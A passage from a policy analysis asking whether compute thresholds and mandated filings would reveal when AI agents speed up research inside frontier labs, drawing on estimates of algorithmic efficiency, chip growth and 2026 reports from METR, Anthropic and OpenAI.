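| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
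|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

These are shares of money, whereas the laws count operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between trials. Suppose final runs take 10% of a lab's R&D spending at 40% utilisation and everything else runs at 20%. The final runs' share of operations is then:

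(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 18%

That is nearly double their share of spending, but more than four-fifths of the R&D operations still happen outside the final runs.

### Could the other 90% count toward a threshold?

A lab's computing outside final training runs includes experiments, models that it trains but never releases, and the generation of synthetic data. The EU counts some synthetic data generation as training compute, so a European notice could cover more than the final run, though it would generally leave out exploratory research.

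Small models can instead lower the proportion of a lab's computing that is reported. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o mini probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, so its final run alone would not have reached even the EU threshold. The proportion of a lab's computing that appears in a notice could therefore be higher or lower than the proportion it spends on final runs, and an official couldn't work out one from the other.

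### 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute than GPT-4.5's. It also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 to develop once experiments are included. If OpenAI had reported the size of both final runs, officials would have seen a decline while the company's research computing was growing quickly.

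Total spending has grown faster still. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, so the projected $9 billion for R&D would have been a little over half, down from nearly three-quarters in 2024. The comparison is rough because it mixes projections made at different times, but it suggests that inference was taking a growing share.

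No outsider appears to have published a newer breakdown of a leading lab's computing into final runs, experiments and inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group now estimates the computing that five large developers use for R&D and for inference. The estimates include the rented chips each company uses, which makes them more relevant here than estimates of what it owns.

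The labs know the answer, and Anthropic has started to publish some of it. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's reasoning that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Publication is voluntary, so Anthropic could stop at any time.

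### A fleet of a million chips

Suppose a lab's chips have a combined peak speed of 10^21 operations per second, about the same as a million H100s. This is a realistic size for a leading lab. Epoch AI calculated from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million chips at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, the imaginary fleet performs this many operations in 90 days:

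10^21 × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^27

If the lab reports one training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in that time, the run accounts for about 16% of the total. The other 84%, or 2.6 × 10^27 operations, is more than 25 times California's threshold for a model.

Suppose the lab spends most of that remainder serving customers. The next quarter, it trains another model of the same size but moves half of the chips that were serving customers to research agents and the experiments they launch. The reported figure is 5 × 10^26 both times. A lab would be reluctant to turn away so many paying customers, but a growing lab could keep serving them with its old chips and give all the new ones to the agents.

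Inference for the agents might need only a small share of the fleet. The 10,000 agents in the earlier EU example need 2 × 10^17 operations per second to generate text, which is 0.05% of what this fleet delivers. They would need more to read long documents and code, and inference often uses chips inefficiently, but even if these factors raised the total twentyfold, the agents would use only 1%. Most of the chips a lab assigned to automated research would probably be running experiments.

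OpenAI has described a real shift of this kind. On 7 August 2026 it found preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so it restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall, and OpenAI concluded that when controls block one use of compute, researchers find another. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by only about 2%, so a government that knew only the total would have missed almost all of the change.

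### What OpenAI's agents do

The chip figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. Its sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, measures how much research OpenAI's agents do. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

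Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems. Even the work that agents did well would be hard to see in a filing, because an agent that watches a training run adds nothing to the run's operation count.

To judge success in its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions with coding agents. Task length was an estimate of how long a person would have needed. The company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. A task could count as successful even if a person helped, and over the previous six months more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. The November figures for unaided work therefore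 use a stricter standard.

OpenAI's researchers were delegating a different mix of tasks by October than in March, and some of the improvement may have come from learning which tasks to hand over, so the doubling doesn't mean that the agents became twice as good. The percentages also cover only work that researchers chose to delegate, so they don't show what share of OpenAI's research the agents did.

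The November report also estimates that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. OpenAI priced this usage at the rates it charges outside customers, so the figures are neither cash payments nor the company's costs. Some of the fourfold increase could reflect a move to more expensive models, but agents' running time increased too. In August the research organisation got 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, and by October agents were averaging 5.7 such days per researcher. Running time measures activity, as The Rundown AI notes, and an agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful.

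These sums are small compared with a lab's computing budget. At $2,400 a day each, 1,000 researchers would use about $876 million a year, less than 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend in 2026. That total leaves out the experiments that agents start, and the average may be well above the median, since some researchers' usage reached $23,000 a day. But list prices probably overstate what the usage costs OpenAI.

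The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI links the rise to greater use of its coding agent, Codex, but says it also had much more computing available.

People still did most of the thinking about what to try. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output in September's data, and researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgement. The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for pre-training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

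### The wait before release

A lab can use a model in its research for months before outsiders can test it. GPT-4 spent six months inside OpenAI, which is a relatively long wait, and GPT-6 Astra spent at least six weeks. According to the dates in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI was running experiments on Astra-class models by 20 July 2026, mostly to test new security measures, and released Astra on 3 September. Those experiments show that researchers had Astra to work with, but not that it was already helping with other research.

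Limited releases make the deployment date harder to define. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. The public got no model of the same class until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). California's law would probably count the April release as deployment, since the organisations were using the model to secure their own software. Anthropic's own staff could have used Mythos Preview before either release.

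The wait matters most for California's transparency report, which isn't due until deployment. AI's role in a lab's research can change a lot before then. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings used in the measure.

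Independent checks also take time. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research for models that existed on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in July. The lab had those sixteen weeks to use and improve the models before the public could read this.

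### What officials can't find out for themselves

Users' complaints, researchers' tests and journalists' articles provide evidence about a released model even if its developer doesn't cooperate. There is almost no such evidence about a model that stays inside a lab. Regulators therefore can't independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how a lab uses them, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which compared EU and US rules in January 2026.

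The paper describes a circular problem. To decide whether a law covers a model, officials may need to know its training compute, its abilities and how the lab uses it, but they may have no power to demand those facts until they show that the law applies. The paper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025. The bill would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, far more than any notice of training compute would contain, but the department would still have to know which developer to ask.

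New York's disclosure statements partly solve this by identifying the large developers. The paper contrasts the AI rules with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

The closest equivalent at an AI lab has been voluntary. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, with access to internal test results, data on training compute and staffing, and about 15 employees. METR concluded that progress had sped up and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But the public can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers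 move faster.

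## Can a lab advance quickly without larger training runs?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This fits METR's conclusion that training compute did not explain Anthropic's faster progress. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. He thought progress might keep speeding up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow.

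In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that the totals include reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. One reply pointed out that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

A lab can improve its models without a larger training run by using better algorithms and data, distilling a large model into a smaller one, adding reinforcement learning, or letting a finished model use more compute on each task.

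### Better algorithms and data

A lab with a better training method can train an equally good model with less compute, or a better model with the same amount. Better data has the same effect, because a model learns more from each operation when its training data contains fewer junk web pages.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published in September 2026, measured the gains from newer data and newer training recipes separately. It took one representative public training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10^19 operations, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency about 1.57-fold a year.

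The piece also cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many of the data improvements look like work automated researchers could do by trial and error. An agent could filter a dataset in a new way, train a small model on it and compare the scores. Each trial would use far less compute than any legal threshold.

Estimates from published models are higher. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the gain at about threefold a year, which was the standard figure for a while. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gave a range of two- to sixfold, also based on 2024 research.

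Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, revised the figure upwards. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and assumed this relationship:

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is the amount that capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore:

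e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The plausible range is 1 to 50, mainly because k differs widely between the three families. On the same scale, frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year. Better methods would have produced about 0.3 of those units with training compute held fixed, so on the central estimate, more than half of the progress did not need larger runs.

Epoch AI's 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The highest recent estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least training compute used to reach a given capability level over time. At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold a year with data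 and model size held fixed.

These rates determine how soon a lab could match a model that took 10^26 operations with only 10^25. The time in years is 1 ÷ log₁₀(yearly gain). For a threefold yearly gain, that is 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 years.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^25 operations do the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (small models) | 1.57-fold | 5.1 years |
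| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60-fold | About 7 months |

### Do the gains depend on scale?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that efficiency gains depend on the size of training runs, although the yearly rates suggest steady improvement at every size. Earlier research had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models one at a time, and added estimates for those they could not test, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

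Gundlach and colleagues think the rest comes from methods that work better at larger scale. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grew as compute increased. Epoch AI estimates from their results that the advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from switching to transformers and better balancing model size and data.

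Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation. But if they are right, a lab needs large runs to get the full benefit of its best ideas, and may need large experiments to recognise those ideas. Compute reports would then be a better guide to progress than the yearly rates imply.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) also finds that scale matters most at the frontier. In data on 809 models, training compute explained 80–90% of the best models' performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But after adjusting for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

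This seems to conflict with the finding that better methods supplied over half of frontier progress. One likely reason is that the data used by Mertens and colleagues end in March 2025, so they include few of the models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's review notes that capabilities improved over the following year without much growth in training compute, and Anthropic's disclosure supports this. Scale still matters, but recent evidence suggests it explains less of the progress than it did in 2023.

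### Distillation

A small "student" model can be trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. These outputs give the student more information than ordinary text, such as the probability the teacher assigned to each alternative word, so it learns faster than it would without the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI.

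The lab still has to train the teacher first, and a student generally doesn't exceed its teacher's capabilities. Distillation is therefore a poor way to advance frontier capabilities but a good way to use them with less compute. If a student uses a tenth as many parameters per token, a lab can run about ten times as many research agents on the same chips. This increase can't be inferred from the amount of compute used to train the student.

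### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Around September 2024, researchers developed ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering. Until then, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The new techniques cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth.

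OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model probably built on GPT-4o, shows that a little extra training can substantially improve a model. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although o1 also used more compute to answer each question.

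Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Adding 10% would bring it to about 4.2 × 10^25. An official who saw both figures on EU notices could not be sure that compute had risen, because the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error.

A lab can repeat this several times on one pre-trained model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. A lab that did the same today might have to notify the European Commission only once in that time.

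Reinforcement learning can't keep growing indefinitely without noticeably raising total training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could scale it up tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training after eight months, and the next tenfold increase would multiply total compute by more than five. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected labs to reach the point where such increases require much more total compute within about a year, and then to return to larger training totals. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models nevertheless stayed under 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning.

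### More computing at the time of use

A finished model can also do better if it uses more computing on each task. It can reason for longer, check its work with software tools, or try several times and keep the best answer. Suppose an agent finds a working fix for a slow training program in 20% of its attempts, and an automatic test can recognise a working fix. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

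1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

The lab has used ten times as much inference and no additional training. Extra inference suits AI research when a test can measure the result, such as a program's speed. It helps less when agents have to judge which question is worth studying.

Tools can have a similar effect. Epoch AI shows that OpenAI's o3 performs much better with tools than without them, at the same training compute. A lab could keep one model for six months and greatly improve the software around it. None of the thresholds reviewed in *Beyond Training* (2026) imposes a duty based on inference, so the lab would have nothing new to report under them.

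### Above the threshold or below it

Competition gives a leading lab a strong reason to spend its efficiency gains on better models instead of cheaper ones, so its main models will probably stay above the thresholds. But a count of operations doesn't show how much capability the lab got from each one. Suppose a lab trains one model a year, using 2 × 10^26 operations each time, and reports that same figure every year. If its efficiency triples each year, the third model is as good as one that would have taken 1.8 × 10^27 operations with the first year's methods. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, the equivalent is 2 × 10^28.

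Anthropic's disclosure shows that the expectation is already wrong for the 10^26 threshold. If the company counts operations as California does, most of its 2026 models are not "frontier models" under SB 53. The law would then not require Anthropic to summarize the risks of using one of them internally, even if that model did most of the lab's research.

McCandlish called the 10^26 threshold a starting point, and since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. IT之家 reports that he expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models, and to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient. He also said the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on 10^26, although press coverage at the time pointed to SB 53's requirement of death, injury or catastrophic harm.

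Smaller developers, by contrast, fall below thresholds because they can reproduce what frontier models did a year or two earlier with less compute. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over roughly two years, according to Mertens and colleagues. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if this continues, someone could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip, which no compute rule could monitor. That would be a serious problem for controlling dangerous models, but it matters less for detecting internal acceleration, because a developer with few chips can't run many research agents or experiments.

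### Fixed and relative thresholds

Lowering a threshold covers more models, and the number above any fixed threshold is already growing. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts are based on the assumption that training runs would keep growing quickly, so they may be too high if other labs have followed Anthropic's path.

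A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that applies to every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which is steady enough for regulators to plan their staffing. As the largest training run grew, the threshold would rise and ordinary models would no longer be covered.

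A relative threshold could move in the wrong direction for detecting acceleration, though. If the largest run used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok-3, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25. If a competitor then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26. A lab that had matched that competitor with 9 × 10^25 operations would then fall below the threshold because it was so efficient. Officials would also need to know the size of the largest run, which labs usually keep secret.

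### Compute as a first filter

Rising efficiency leads some critics to question compute thresholds themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker's argument that fixed thresholds are shortsighted because the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that they were only meant to select models for a closer look. Heim and Koessler would choose safety measures based on the capability tests and risk assessments that follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise assigns separate purposes to compute, capability and risk thresholds, and advises against basing high-stakes decisions on compute alone.

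Using compute as a filter to decide which models to examine is a good answer to the objection that compute predicts danger poorly, as long as the filter catches the models that matter. A threshold of 10^26 operations now misses some of the most capable models. A threshold of 10^25 would catch more of them, but regulators would also have to examine many ordinary models. They could add a capability test for models that fall below the lower threshold.

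The defence is weaker for internal acceleration because testing one model measures what it can do but not how quickly the lab got there. Officials would have to compare successive models and allow for the compute each one used. Ho and colleagues tried a simpler version that looks only for a jump in how fast capability scores rise. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed. In real data up to 2025, it found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled around April 2024. That was several months before reasoning models appeared, and the scores alone don't show whether AI doing the research contributed.

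## If a lab's research sped up sharply, would its filings change?

A lab could double the pace of its research without changing the compute filings it sends to governments. Some filings would change if it also bought more chips or trained new models more often, but labs do both even when their research isn't speeding up.

### One lab's year of filings

A hypothetical US lab in 2027 has billions of dollars in revenue, sells its models in Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It owns the equivalent of a million H100s, in clusters it has already reported. Every 1 February and 1 August it starts training a new model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which uses 200,000 of the chips for about six weeks. It releases each model three months after training begins. It settles the size of a run two weeks in advance, so its EU notice is due by the day the run starts. In this scenario, the 2023 US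 order is still in force and the Commerce Department has adopted the quarterly notices it proposed.

On 1 April, AI agents take over most of the research and the lab's progress doubles in speed. The year could then go in three ways:

- The fleet and the training runs stay the same size.
- A million more chips start work in June, and the August run is twice as large.
- The fleet stays the same, but from May the lab starts a new run every three months.

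| Due | Filing | Fleet and runs unchanged | Fleet and runs double | Runs every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | US notice | One run planned | One run and new clusters planned | One run planned |
| 1 February | EU notice | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 15 April | US notice | One run planned | One run and new clusters planned | Two runs planned |
| 1 May | EU notice | None | None | 3.0 × 10^26 |
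| 1 May | California transparency report, EU Model Report | New model | New model | New model |
| 15 July | US notice | One run planned | One run planned, new clusters acquired | Two runs planned |
| 1 August | EU notice | 3.0 × 10^26 | 6.0 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 August | California transparency report, EU Model Report | None | None | New model |
| 15 October | US notice | One run planned | One run planned | Two runs planned |
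| 1 November | EU notice | None | None | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 November | California transparency report, EU Model Report | New model | New model | New model |
| End of each quarter | Summaries to California, New York and Illinois | Risk low | Risk low | Risk low |

The US entries count the runs planned for the next six months. A real notice might have been vaguer. The cloud customer proposal would have produced no filing, because the lab is American and owns its chips.

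If the fleet and runs stay the same, every entry could be the same as in a year when people did all the research. The lab might still disclose the change elsewhere in its filings. Its safety framework might require a new review once agents work "extensively" inside the company, and the next summary to the states could then mention them. The August EU notice could also change if the lab read the Commission's exclusion for "lessons learnt by humans" literally and counted the agents' experiments. However, the lab would have good reason to prefer the other reading.

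If the lab doubles its fleet, the earliest sign is a notice that reaches Washington on 15 January, eleven weeks before the research speeds up. Large data centres take a long time to build, so the lab had to plan its new clusters well before it knew what its agents would be able to do. The notice is therefore evidence of the lab's spending plans. Officials could learn the clusters' size by asking follow-up questions, but they would see the larger training run only if the European Commission shared its August notice.

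More frequent runs give the clearest signal, because the lab files four EU notices that year instead of two. The extra notice on 1 May comes only a month after the change, but on its own it could mean the lab was adding a product. Officials might want to wait for the November notice before concluding that the schedule had changed.

Even then, the government wouldn't know why the lab was doing more runs. Two more runs a year take 6 × 10^26 operations, about 5% of what this fleet can do in a year at 40% utilisation, so the lab could have done them at any time without help from AI. The public would also notice the extra model in August without reading any filing.

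Outsiders had a similar problem in the spring of 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos Preview two months after that. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether progress was accelerating, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might have explained it.

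### Ordinary growth in chips

A doubled fleet would be hard to tell from normal growth. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate holds, total capacity will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too. The imaginary lab grew more slowly, from one million chips to two million in a year.

Suppose officials investigated any lab that grew more than fivefold a year, twice the usual rate. The industry as a whole would have triggered that rule in 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold. The cause was a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI systems were doing very little AI research at the time.

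Individual labs' computing capacity also grows unevenly, because chips arrive a building at a time. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 that June. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. One new site can double a lab's capacity within weeks, whether or not its research has sped up.

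Training runs have long grown by an average of fourfold a year. The imaginary lab's August run was twice as large as its February run, which matches that trend, so an official in Brussels would have no reason to find it odd.

### Does faster research need more chips?

The best argument that acceleration would have to show in filings is that testing ideas takes chips. An idea for a better training method is of little use until someone has tested it. If agents come up with ten times as many ideas but the lab can still test only 1,000 a month, most of the ideas will sit in a queue. To go much faster, the lab would need more compute for experiments, and a government that tracked clusters would see it buying chips.

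How strong this argument is depends on how well research labour can replace experiment compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and a lab responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. A standard formula for research output is:

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

L is research labour by people or agents, E is experiment compute, and a is the weight on labour. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = L^a × E^(1−a). When σ is above 1, economists call the inputs substitutes, because plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits R.

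Let a be 0.5, and let L, E and R all start at 1. If agents raise research labour tenfold and σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and research output becomes:

R = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8

The same calculation for other values gives:

| σ | Ten times the labour, same compute | Ten times the labour, twice the compute | Unlimited labour, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.5 | No limit |
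| 2 | 4.3 | 5.2 | No limit |

At σ = 0.5, a lab gains a lot from doubling its compute, and without more compute it can at most double its pace. At σ = 2, doubling compute helps much less, so the lab could speed up sharply without buying more chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. They fitted two versions of the formula, and found that labour and compute were substitutes in the baseline version but complements in the "frontier experiments" version.

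Unlike the baseline version, the frontier version adjusts research compute for the size of the most advanced models. Suppose a lab's research compute grows tenfold, but so does the compute needed to train a leading model. The lab then has ten times as much compute for experiments by the baseline measure but no more by the frontier measure, because it can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which the data can't settle. The data also cover only four companies and end before AI agents did much research.

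Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who have both written about this feedback loop, think a fixed number of chips would limit research less than it seems. As algorithms become more efficient, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can test more ideas. Agents could also design experiments more carefully or run them at a smaller scale. These points are persuasive for ideas that work at any scale, but weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable methods show their full benefit only in large runs.

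Research from autumn 2026 leaves the question open. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour, but leaves it out of its model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute and the inference that agents need as separate inputs, and notes that human labour or training compute could also run short. A lab might therefore have plenty of chips to run agents but too few for experiments, or the reverse.

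But even a severe bottleneck would not make the filings very informative. Suppose a lab with a million chips uses 30% of them for experiments. Over a year its fleet grows 2.5-fold, in line with the industry's additions, and it raises the share used for experiments to 40%. The lab now runs experiments on a million chips instead of 300,000, enough to support much faster research. An official who saw only the size of the fleet would see ordinary growth.

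A filing showing that a lab's chip fleet had stopped growing would be more informative, because at σ = 0.5 the lab's research could not go much faster unless it moved chips from other uses. Such a filing would give a government some reassurance, but it would not rule out a near-doubling of research speed.

### How acceleration became known in 2026

The public learned of a real case on 5 November 2026, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company had been improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, as Lorica reports.

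Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this to estimate AI's own contribution. If a lab's pace rises from 1 to 2 and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.8. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 1.7, and one version of its model assumes it was only 1.2 in May. If so, most of the change happened within the span of two or three of the quarterly notices that the Commerce Department once proposed.

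The figure of 1.7 is METR's finding in another form, so it is only as reliable as that finding. METR's public evidence is mostly a capability index that combines many benchmark scores. The speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR relied more on evidence that Anthropic redacted and outsiders can't check, including its reasons for crediting AI with most of the recent gains.

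Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the pace of AI progress. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, the combined growth is 24-fold. Doubling that pace means growth of 24², or 576-fold, a year. If training compute still grows fourfold, efficiency has to grow 144-fold, which is about 2.8 times its old pace. Cotra's own range for this speedup was two to three times. She gave labour and experiment compute equal weight, so she squared the range and concluded that research labour had to be four to nine times as productive. She raised this to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

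Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which is close, but such reports are weak evidence. When an earlier survey suggested that Mythos had made employees four times as productive, Redwood Research asked the company, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. Counting output has problems too. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

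The most serious challenge to the 80% figure is about chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to R&D compute, which includes experiments. He argues that a lab whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more compute to match. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post:

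pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

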